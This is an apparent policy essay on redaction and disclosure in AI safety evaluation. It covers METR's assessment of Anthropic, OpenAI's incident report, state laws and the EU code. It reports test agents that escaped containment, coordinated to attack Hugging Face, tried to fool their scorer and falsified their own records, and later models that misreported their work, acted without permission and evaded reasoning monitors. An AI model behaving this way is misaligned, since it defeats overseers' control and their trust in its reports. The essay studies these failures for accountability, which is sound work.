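The November assessment asked how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. This matters because a company whose models improve their successors could advance faster than its own or anyone else's safeguards. METR received data on training methods and computing power, unreleased models' scores and forecasts for a future model, and it interviewed staff. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the speedup.

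METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a warning that METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for them. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some cuts hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

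Without a redaction summary statement, readers would have mistaken the published evidence for METR's whole case. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, inferred that METR had a stronger case than the one it could print. He particularly regretted the loss of its analysis of bottlenecks, the shortages or difficulties that might stop research from speeding up further. METR reported finding none that clearly would, but readers who want to know whether research will be even faster next year have to take that largely on trust.

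Some of the evidence Anthropic allowed to be published was valuable. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. That argument fails once the scores of unreleased models are included. Anthropic could have withheld those scores, which would have left public debate less informed.

On the same day, METR published a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), after reading a private version of the August risk report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

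The private and public versions of the August report also gave different impressions of how close Anthropic was to doubling its research speed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares them. The public version described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

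The public sentence fairly described Anthropic's best guess but left out the company's doubt about it. That doubt was more useful than the guess for judging whether a warning threshold was near. The omitted remark contains no training method or chemical recipe, and it is hard to see how a rival could have used it. The open and closed reports on MI5's false evidence differed in the same way. The consequences were much milder in Anthropic's case because an outsider had read both versions and could publish the comparison within about three months.

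### Few of the cuts concerned misuse

In these METR reviews, only the fifth cut in the Opus 4.6 report was individually labeled as a public safety redaction, and METR thought that label was incomplete. The 2025 pilot gave misuse as one of two general reasons, but a competitor would want most of the subjects it covered, such as training methods and differences between models. Anthropic justified the November cuts entirely by how the removed text might help other developers. On this record, trade secrets account for most of the documented cuts, including the most consequential.

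The record is narrow. It concerns sabotage and automated research, and nearly all of it comes from one company, which has let METR describe its cuts. Reviews of biological or chemical risk would presumably need more cuts to prevent misuse. The companies in the Frontier Risk Report made an unknown number of redactions, and METR did not itemise the reasons.

Developers have good reasons to protect trade secrets. A competitor may be able to copy in a few weeks a training method that took a company months and a great deal of money to find. Embedded evaluators can accidentally learn of such methods and may later work for a rival. Evaluators' computers are also a target. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached no sensitive information.

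Anthropic's wording in November also hints at a less selfish reason. Amodei had called on the industry in September to slow down, and someone who believes AI is advancing dangerously fast has reason not to help other developers speed up. This is a concern about public safety, but it differs from misuse because the harm would come from many companies moving faster, even if none of them intended it.

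Commercially sensitive facts often determine how large the risk is. Suppose a company's models gain 10 points on an ability index in one year and 20 in the next. If the computing power used for training grew at the same rate in both years, AI assistance could well explain the difference. If the company suddenly bought far more chips, AI assistance might explain very little. An outsider cannot choose between these explanations without information about computing power, which Anthropic named in October as one of two commercially sensitive things. In the 2025 pilot, too, the cuts that METR considered material were about computing power and the differences between models.

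A developer can sometimes publish a comparison instead of the number. "Training compute grew about as fast in both years" would be enough in the invented case, without revealing the size of the budget. Old figures also lose much of their commercial value as methods change, so a developer could promise to release them after a year or two. Neither remedy is complete, because some of the November cuts were hard even to describe, and figures released two years late are of little use to someone deciding now whether research is moving too fast.

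### A request from Parliament

Within weeks of the assessment, the British House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade argued that a company can keep secrets from competitors without keeping them from everyone. Its chair, Liam Byrne, asked Anthropic for the unredacted text on November 27. Pip White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of December 4. White said the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers, but accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and called them serious.

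Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He recognised the case for not publishing commercial material, but saw no reason why the committee could not read it in confidence, and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. He added that Anthropic's reasoning strengthened the worry that AI companies put competition with each other ahead of public safety.

Byrne has the stronger argument so far. Anthropic's stated reason is that rivals would benefit, but a confidential copy would help them only if it leaked. That is possible, and a committee of politicians may well be less practised at guarding technical secrets than an evaluator working on company laptops, but White did not make that argument or offer a reading room or a briefing. Mowshowitz was willing to accept the redactions if there would otherwise be no report, and suggested that the US Congress subpoena the full text. The two positions are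 compatible because one concerns what everyone may read and the other concerns what a legislature may read.

### Evidence as well as verdicts

Readers of the November assessment have METR's verdict and only part of its evidence. Some weeks earlier, METR employee Ajeya Cotra had argued in a personal capacity that verdicts alone are not worth very much at present (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). Cotra thinks that most of the company safety claims evaluators are said to "verify" or "audit" are too vague to verify, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra argues that the field lacks concrete evidence and that outsiders should publish as much of it as they can.

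Cotra expects three benefits from publishing detailed reports. Companies would learn how their competitors handle practical problems such as monitoring, in enough detail to try the same methods. They rarely share such details privately, for legal and social reasons, so published reports are their main source. Scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain from going fast, could also join the discussion of standards. Finally, readers could judge the evaluators by checking their evidence and methods for mistakes. If an evaluator publishes only a rating, it can be careless or too friendly to the company without anyone noticing.

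Cotra thinks readers would still have to trust that the evaluator was not lying, but not that it had judged every hard scientific question correctly. She concedes that evaluators will never publish everything. METR described the methods it used to investigate the Hugging Face break-in but left out its prompts and code.

The November assessment is a good test of this argument, and on the whole it supports Cotra. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its staff and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about how to combine it. Brinsa notes that the headline figure was the judgment of most, evidently not all, of the METR staff involved. Other experts might reach a different answer from such ambiguous evidence, but they cannot try without the data. Withholding the data would have mattered less if METR had measured the figure directly.

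The first benefit Cotra lists, that companies can copy each other's safety practices from public reports, conflicts with Anthropic's reason for the cuts, which is to keep other companies from copying its research. Safety practices can often be shared without revealing that research. For example, an account of how often a monitor misses a misbehaving agent helps a competitor build a better monitor but does little to speed up the competitor's model training. Training methods are harder to share this way, because they affect both how capable a model becomes and whether it behaves well. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests a partial solution for access, though not for publication. Evaluators could inspect a random sample of training environments, since such material is sensitive mainly in bulk.

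### A narrower right to redact

Charnock and colleagues would still let the developer see the report before publication and redact it, but only to remove sensitive information. The evaluator would retain editorial control, so the developer could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. The evaluator would also state whether any redacted information was material to the conclusions.

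METR's November terms already met part of this proposal, because METR could publish its main conclusions and report that the cuts were important. But the right to redact was not narrow enough. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which includes almost everything an embedded evaluator learns. A right that broad lets the developer decide which facts readers get, even if the evaluator can state its opinion freely. A narrow right would list the protected subjects, such as the amount of compute or the details of a training method, and require a reason for each cut that the evaluator could contest.

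The same proposal also addresses pressures that redaction clauses can't prevent. Evaluators who depend on a developer's goodwill, or hope to work there, may soften a report before the developer asks. Charnock and colleagues suggest waiting periods before an evaluator can join a company it has assessed, rotation of staff between reviews, and protection from lawsuits for testing within the agreed limits. Each has drawbacks in a field with few qualified people. Rotation means new staff have to learn a developer's systems from scratch, and a waiting period discourages the candidates evaluators most need.

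The developer and the evaluator may also disagree about whether a fact is sensitive, so their contract has to name who decides. Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency makes that decision itself after consulting the departments it reviews. An AI evaluator with full editorial control could do the same, but under current arrangements a developer that is overruled may not invite the evaluator back. If the developer decides, as it did in November, the evaluator's main protection is the right to tell readers how much of the evidence is missing.

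## Publishing the findings of incidents and failed tests

A redaction clause specifies what a developer may remove from an outside report. A developer can also limit the report earlier, by choosing which events and questions the outside investigators may examine. OpenAI did this in the summer of 2026, after its agents attacked another company.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a highly capable research model that it did not plan to release. It ran them as agents with some safeguards switched off, in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet and from each other. Some of the tasks were impossible. Agents began exchanging messages, got onto the internet, and broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging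 Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. On July 20, after an internal alert, OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible, and it announced this on July 21. OpenAI says the attack did not affect its customers' data.

### Two reports on the same day

OpenAI ran its own investigation of the attack and invited two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Redwood Research's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, to investigate it too. Both accounts came out on August 26. OpenAI's account covers the whole incident in 37 pages, while *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers a much smaller part of it in 91 pages.

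| | OpenAI's report | Report by Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | From May 2026 to the response after the attack | June 26 to July 13, with nearly all transcripts from July 7 or later |
| Main subject | The course of events, the technical controls that failed and the planned repairs | What the agents did, how they cooperated and why they joined in |
| Evidence | OpenAI's own investigation, with outside advisers engaged to validate key findings | About 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files |
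| Control of the text | OpenAI | The three investigators, subject to OpenAI's redactions |
| Left out | A separate review of how OpenAI responds to such incidents, which was still under way | Earlier incidents in training, a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, OpenAI's investigation and its planned repairs |

OpenAI drew on the outside investigation for its own report. The investigators did not see that report before publication, and their job did not include checking its claims. One claim is that the safeguards on OpenAI's released products would have detected the attack as unsafe. Anthropic made a similar claim about its own three incidents, which Representative Casar said nobody outside could evaluate without the logs. Wijk and colleagues had transcripts but did not examine this claim either.

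The published reports corrected the public account of the agents' motives. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that press accounts commonly described the attack as an attempt to cheat on the test. The investigators found that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged messages joined the attack. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the group. That finding is more useful than the details of the break-in to anyone deciding how far to trust such models.

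The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, from July 29 to July 31. They wrote a private report with questions about how the company had assembled the data, and OpenAI invited them back on August 5 and 6. In a second private report, they pointed out that the data was incomplete, so they returned on August 15 and 16 to work with a fuller set. On that visit they discovered that a word they had taken for a project phase was the name of an agent, one of the main organisers. If they had stopped after the planned two days, they might have published the mistake.

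The investigation still had weaknesses. The transcripts were so long that the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents, which they called often unreliable. A small part of the communication of the agents under investigation was missing from the data. Those agents had also falsified small passages of their own records, in about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated. An incident report about AI agents may therefore rest on evidence that its subjects have altered, and the investigators were right to give the figure.

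### What OpenAI could remove

OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. The two sides tried to agree on wording to describe each redaction. A redaction summary statement on the first page covers any important redactions they could not agree how to describe, of which there were none.

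The most visible restriction was on quoting the agents' intermediate reasoning. The private report to OpenAI contained over 100 verbatim excerpts, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, citing intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased some of the others, putting the paraphrases in curly braces and using angle brackets where they were unsure what the original meant.

This is a good way to handle a cut because, like the bracketed summaries in Canadian intelligence reviews, it shows where the text has changed. It also separates the investigators' wording from their guesses. But a paraphrase loses tone, which can matter when the subject is motive. One of the unaltered excerpts reads "We've found other agents!", and a neutral summary would hide the excitement the investigators were trying to document.

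The limit on the number of excerpts is hard to justify. Developers presumably guard raw reasoning because competitors could train models on it, but seventy more short excerpts would hardly help anyone do that. A limit on total words would have protected OpenAI about as well, and would have let the investigators choose which passages readers most needed to see verbatim. OpenAI also cited intellectual property for two other cuts, a figure about the transcripts and part of an agent's name.

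OpenAI also gave feedback unrelated to secrets, and the investigators responded by making corrections and changing the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Readers cannot see these changes, though a change in emphasis can soften a finding more than omitting a number would.

The investigators write in a footnote that they felt pressure because a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident, and that this affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They nevertheless stand by their substantive claims and conclusions. The footnote is unusually candid, and it lets readers reasonably assume that the report's criticisms are on the mild side.

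### Questions outside the scope

OpenAI's own report describes several early warnings. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a test of hacking ability. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. An internal service failed late on July 4, and the next day responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs, and resumed its hacking tests on July 7. The attack on Hugging Face arose from tests that began within a day of the restart.

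These events raise the questions of what the staff on call knew on June 27, who could have overruled them, and whether anyone senior approved the restart on July 7. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not yet understand that the agents were communicating or why it mattered, and it concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It doesn't explain in that account why the leaders didn't learn what the responders knew.

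The outside investigators could not answer these questions either. The events of May came before the period OpenAI had set. Those of late June and early July fell within it, but the datasets OpenAI supplied focused on July 7 to 13. The investigators had seven questions to answer, and the topics they list under them all concern the agents: the sequence of their actions, their cooperation, reasons for joining and tampering with records. OpenAI's own investigation was out of scope.

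Forlini stresses how narrow the assignment was, and the criticism can be taken further. OpenAI chose to have outsiders examine only the part of its failure that concerned the models. The resulting 91-page report is full of strange and memorable agent behaviour. A reader could easily finish it thinking that the agents had caused the incident, with little sense that people at OpenAI had seen warning signs six weeks earlier.

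Wijk and colleagues say it is very valuable to bring in independent researchers early. OpenAI was still working out what had happened while they were there, and its staff made time for them in an unusually busy period. The company shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts and twice invited them back to see more data. They call the exercise "an excellent precedent". The report's first page of text lists what was out of scope.

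The reply gives convincing reasons for accepting the job. With six days on site, a wider investigation would have been shallower, and a refusal would probably have left the public with only OpenAI's account. Its case for the terms is weaker. Interviewing the staff who handled the June alert would not have taken many more days, and a company that can share a thousand transcripts of its most sensitive model can presumably share a few internal messages about a decision to let a test continue.

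Limiting an investigation's scope can withhold as much as redacting its report, but it leaves no gap in the text. A redaction summary statement doesn't cover what was left out this way, because it was never in the report. Sir Jonathan Jones's inquiry into MI5 had this defect, because his instructions excluded people's reasons for acting as they did.

Investigators should at least list the subjects they excluded, as Wijk and colleagues did. They could also state whether they think those subjects matter for explaining the incident, and who, if anyone, is examining them. In this case, they might have written, without revealing a secret: "We did not examine why the test continued after June 27. We consider this important, and OpenAI is reviewing it internally." Readers could then ask the company when its review would be finished and whether it would publish the result.

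Settling the scope in two stages would also help. Before the first visit, nobody outside OpenAI knew which dates or decisions mattered. The investigators could have read for two days and then proposed their own questions, and the report could have recorded any that OpenAI refused. OpenAI did something similar with the data, adding more after each private report, but apparently not with the questions.

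### Anthropic's missing filters

Hugging Face knew that someone had broken into its systems, so the public would have heard about the attack even if OpenAI had kept quiet. But many failures at a developer have no outside victim to report them.

Anthropic disclosed one such incident in its risk report of August 14, 2026. The Next Web reports that the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone make a biological weapon did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test the models from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they had been vetted by outside vendors, many with weak screening. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the records of suspicious conversations, so Anthropic had to check the raw transcripts to find out whether anyone had abused the gap.

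Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything people typed on the platforms in those eleven months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the remaining 440 came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the 62, plus 30 randomly chosen deliberate tests. They found a few conversations on topics with both peaceful and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

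The result is only partly reassuring, because staff could miss whatever Sonnet 5 failed to flag, and nobody outside the company has repeated the check. Anthropic wrote that the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it did not know about. An outside tip had already led it to a second failure on the contractor platforms that same month, April 2026. A few contractors had obtained a key that gave them access to models outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, then among the most capable models, which ran without the biological filters for about two weeks.

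This disclosure is close to a model for others. It includes the dates, the number of people, the cause, the method of the review and the effect on an earlier conclusion. Anthropic had published its February risk report while the gap was still open, without considering the contractor platforms, and it has now raised its rating of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low". None of this helps an attacker, since the gap is closed, and it may help other developers look for the same mistake, as Anthropic intended.

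Zvi Mowshowitz thought somewhat better of Anthropic after reading the August report, assuming it was not leaving out the worst without saying so. There is some reason to question that assumption. Anthropic had given one of its models, Mythos 5, access to internal documents and messages and asked whether the draft report omitted or redacted too much. After a 24-minute review, the model objected that Anthropic had completely redacted one of the most informative incidents about how its models behave. It argued that Anthropic could have described the incident more abstractly and that "the public record is poorer for its absence".

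A developer's own model is an odd choice of reviewer, but here it criticized the developer, and Anthropic published the criticism and called the model's criticisms fair. Anthropic did not publish the abstract account of the incident. Readers therefore know that an important incident happened and that a reviewer with access thought it could be described safely, but not what the incident was. An outside evaluator with the same access could determine whether a safe description is possible and, if so, could probably write it in an afternoon.

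### A failed test in the newspaper

The public learned about the failed tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra mostly from journalists. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), published in the Wall Street Journal on September 28, 2026, reported that the company had dropped its plan to release the model in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model had become worse than its predecessor in two ways: it was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe.

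OpenAI confirmed the decision to other media only after the Journal's article, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Jain had given the Journal an interview, so this was not simply a leak, and the company might have announced the decision anyway. But it disclosed little. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports the company's statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but gives no scores and does not explain where the bar was. A reader cannot tell how strict the standard was or how far the model fell short of it.

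Seven weeks later OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and published far more about its faults. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a page on one kind of deception. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, picks out several unflattering results from the card. The new model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work, and in some tests it was also better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI had also found that the new model's resistance to jailbreaks had weakened, and adjusted the model in response.

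The public has a detailed record of the model that passed, but only an interview and a short statement about the one that failed. A reader trying to judge OpenAI's standards would want the reverse. The custom makes some sense if system cards exist to inform customers, who will never use a shelved model. But unreleased models can also do damage. The model that did most to drive the attack on Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

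A developer could publish a short notice whenever safety tests stop a release. It would name the tests, give the model's results beside its predecessor's and the required level, and state whether staff were still using the model. Results on whether the model is honest or asks permission are almost useless to an attacker, who cannot access an unreleased model without stealing it. A result on jailbreaks or weapons knowledge would need more care if the developer had released a closely related model.

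However, publishing failed tests can discourage caution. A developer with a high safety standard will fail more of its own models than one with a low standard, and inattentive readers might conclude that its models are less safe. Publishing the required level beside each result would make this mistake less likely. Developers might also test less, or quietly abandon a weak model before the final tests. This is a good reason to let outsiders know which models a company has trained, so that they could notice if one disappeared.

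### Repair before publication

Software security has a routine for publishing information that is dangerous now but will be harmless later. Someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the people who can fix it, and confirms that their repair works. The finder publishes the details after a set period, even if the repair is not finished. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, has long given makers 90 days.

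OpenAI followed the first step in July. On July 6 it told JFrog, which makes the internal service that OpenAI's agents had taken over, about the flaw they had used. OpenAI published its report seven weeks later. Events that same week in July also show why confirming a fix should be a separate step. By July 6 OpenAI had blocked the agents' route, and the next day it restarted the tests. Agents then found a different flaw in the same service and got out again.

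The first repair may well have closed one hole, but the failure that mattered was that agents could communicate and reach the internet. Confirming a repair after an AI incident should therefore mean trying to reproduce the outcome by any route, preferably with people who did not design the fix. OpenAI later took a broader approach, setting out changes in August to containment, monitoring, training and incident response. It also describes pausing some of its frontier training for two weeks while it strengthened its infrastructure.

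The delay should apply only to technical details. OpenAI acknowledged the attack one day after concluding that its agents were responsible, while the investigation was still running. The acknowledgment gave attackers nothing they could use. Victims need to hear even sooner, because they can't protect themselves until someone tells them. In this case, OpenAI found that its agents had used exposed credentials belonging to users of other services.

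The length of the set period should depend on who has to act. A developer that finds a hole in its own service can close it for everyone at once, so a month may often be enough. If the flaw is in software that other companies also run, as with JFrog's product, each of them has to install the repair, and 90 days may be reasonable. The PHP flaws showed that many owners are slow even then. A developer that needs longer should have to ask for an extension and give a reason, and the evaluator should disclose the request.

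If nobody can repair the flaw, setting a deadline for publishing the method would only delay the harm. The evaluator should instead withhold the method indefinitely but publish that the problem exists and how serious it is. It should review the decision periodically, since the method may become harmless once other models or better defences replace the vulnerable ones.

Misbehaviour such as GPT-6.1 Astra's dishonesty doesn't fit well into the routine of fixing a flaw before publishing it, because developers have no patch for a tendency to deceive. They can train the model further and test it again, but a better score might only mean that the model has learned to recognise the test. Waiting for a confirmed repair could therefore delay publication forever. There is little reason to wait, because knowing that a model sometimes misreports its work gives an attacker no method and alerts users to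 check that work.

### The three parts of an incident report

An incident report has to explain what happened, why the controls and managers failed to prevent it, and how someone could make it happen again. The risks of publishing these three explanations are very different, but reports often mix them in a single paragraph.

The account of what happened covers the dates, the systems involved, the harm and the behaviour of the models. It rarely needs to stay secret once the victim has changed its passwords. Both reports on the Hugging Face attack gave this account at length, and details such as the number of agents or the order of events would probably not help anyone carry out an attack.

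To judge a developer, outsiders most need to know why its controls and managers failed, and there is almost no reason to keep this secret. The exception is a weakness that has not yet been fixed, which justifies a delay. Employees have a fair claim to privacy, but a report can use job titles instead of names. On June 27, responders traced an alert to agents in a hacking test, and the staff on call let the test continue. OpenAI published roughly that much, and publishing the reasons for the decision would have been no more dangerous.

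Forlini notes that OpenAI left out the instructions its researchers gave the agents, and the case for publishing those is less clear-cut. The wording matters because agents told to succeed at any cost would reflect on the company differently from agents given a plain task. But publishing a specially written prompt might show others how to get more hacking ability out of a model. OpenAI could have said whether it used one of the test's standard prompts and, if not, described its changes in general terms.

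Only the account of how to repeat the incident may need to stay secret permanently. This includes the flaws, the order in which an attacker could use them, and any working code. Much of this can be published once the flaws are fixed. Hugging Face's own account of the attack included specific lines of code and was released on July 29, just over two weeks after the break-in ended.

The published record of the attack describes the intrusion almost step by step, even though those details would have been the easiest to justify withholding. It covers the decisions that let the tests continue in only a few sentences. OpenAI acknowledged in its report that it was focusing on technical lessons and reviewing its response to such incidents separately.

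Writing the three accounts as separate documents would make this kind of imbalance easier to see. Each could have its own release date and its own grounds for cuts, so a developer could hold back the technical account until a repair without delaying the others. The developer would also find it harder to cut a manager's decision because it appeared beside an exploit, the way the CIA and others cut an account of a failure along with a nearby secret. If the document on controls and managers were mostly blank, the developer could not justify the cuts by citing the risk of a repeat attack.

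## What laws and governments publish and withhold

OpenAI and Anthropic largely decided for themselves how much to tell the public about their failures in 2026. Some laws now take part of that decision away from developers. California, New York and Illinois require the largest developers to publish safety documents. A European Union code of practice calls for fuller documents, which developers send to a regulator. All four let a developer remove text from the public version, but they differ mainly in whether anyone outside the company can read the removed text.

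### California's redaction clause

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Each must publish a framework that sets out its procedures for managing catastrophic risks, such as an incident in which a model helps to kill more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. With every new model, the developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved.

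The developer may redact these documents only where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction and keep the unredacted text for five years.

The duty to describe cuts could help readers a great deal. If a developer writes, "We removed the amount of computing power because competitors could use it," readers learn that the missing figure has nothing to do with weapons, and they know what to ask for. But the duty applies only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", so a developer can argue that even a description would reveal the secret. That will sometimes be true, and METR found some of Anthropic's November cuts hard to describe for this reason.

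The clause lets a developer in California remove the main evidence for its conclusion as long as that evidence is a trade secret. The US rule on redacting company contracts, by contrast, requires the removed passage to be immaterial.

The law requires only summaries of risk assessments, so a developer can often leave out an awkward result without making a redaction that it would have to describe. The main protection against this is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which the state's attorney general can enforce with civil penalties. The ban does not apply to statements that were reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith, so a developer that left out a result it honestly thought unimportant would probably not be penalized.

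No state official is responsible for comparing the full and public versions. Keeping the full text for five years preserves evidence for an investigation, but investigators would first need a reason to request it.

### Incidents that only officials hear about

California developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office a summary, every three months by default, of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The public cannot obtain any of these documents through a records request. Officials may pass incident reports to legislators, the governor or the federal government after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security.

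The public may learn something from a yearly summary. According to the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from January 1, 2027, the office must send the legislature and the governor a report with anonymised and combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security.

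It will be hard to keep companies anonymous because the law covers so few of them. If the first summary described agents that escaped from a hacking test and attacked another company, newspaper readers would think of OpenAI. A cautious official might therefore publish only a count, which would protect the company but not help anyone judge which controls had failed.

The summary may also cover very few incidents. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. The other two categories are harm from a catastrophic risk and a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls. Deception counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

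OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they attacked Hugging Face, so California's incident rules would probably require a report only if the attack fit their deception category. Some agents had falsified their own records, but lawyers could dispute whether this met the rest of the definition. Anthropic's contractor platforms lacked biological filters for eleven months, which seems to fit none of the rules' four categories. If so, the rules would not have required Anthropic to report this failure even in confidence, though its disclosure was one of the most useful of 2026.

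### New York's faster clock and Illinois's auditor

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's law on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The redaction clause in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* matches California's almost word for word. Developers have only 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Because the office can make rules, it may be able to specify how much detail developers must give about what they redact.

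New York's yearly summary starts in 2028 and must include combined data on incidents and any information the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. It goes to the majority and minority leaders of both chambers, which makes it harder for the party in power to ignore. Both New York and California may let a developer meet an equivalent federal reporting standard instead of the state's own, but only New York's act expressly requires the developer to send the state a copy of each report. California could therefore fail to learn of incidents that its own summary is supposed to cover.

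MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that earlier drafts of the New York law required outside audits, but the final one does not. Illinois has since become the first state to require them. The governor signed the Illinois law on July 6, 2026, according to a guide by the law firm DLA Piper, *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

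The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2028. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything the developer has published with redactions. However, the developer may require the auditor to read the materials on its premises and may restrict notes and copies.

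The auditor checks compliance with one section of the act, which includes the redaction clause. On a plain reading, the auditor should therefore judge whether the developer's redactions were necessary and properly described, a task that neither California nor New York gives to anyone. But the auditor reports only on whether the company "substantially complied" and has a whole safety framework to examine, so may not spend much time on a few redactions.

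The act's weak point is its handling of the auditor's report. The developer receives the report and has 30 days to publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency get the same redacted copy. DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to the full report. The act does exempt full audit reports that officials hold from records requests, so its drafters evidently thought officials might obtain one, perhaps during an investigation.

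A developer could therefore redact an auditor's criticism of its redactions by calling the passage a trade secret. The next outsider with a right to check that claim would be the following year's auditor, whom the developer also chooses. Illinois could fix this without publishing any secrets by letting the attorney general's staff read the full report at the developer's office, under the restrictions that already apply to the auditor.

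### The European Union's full report to a regulator

The EU's *Code of Practice* for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to meet their obligations under the AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code that covers the most advanced models, developers write a detailed report on each model and give it to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. They may redact the AI Office's copy only where a national security law requires it, so they cannot withhold information from the regulator on the grounds that it is a trade secret.

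The contents go well beyond what the three American states ask for. A developer explains why it considers the risks acceptable, what would make that judgment wrong, and how it decided to proceed. It gives all the test results relevant to the risks, with human scores for comparison where they exist. It also supplies at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that it cannot pick the most reassuring ones. The AI Office can ask for more samples.

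Developers also send the AI Office any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. Under the chapter, this should leave evaluators in control of publishing their findings, and an evaluator could cite that provision when negotiating a contract with a developer.

Developers also report serious incidents to the AI Office, by a deadline that depends on the harm. The first report is due within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm. A final report, with an analysis of the causes, is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution. The attack on Hugging Face would fit the cybersecurity breach category much more easily than it fits any of California's categories.

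The public is promised much less, because developers must publish a summary of a model report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, meaning the large-scale dangers of the most advanced models. They can remove anything that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, and the chapter does not require them to mark or explain what they removed. If a model counts as similarly safe to an earlier one, or safer, they need not publish a summary.

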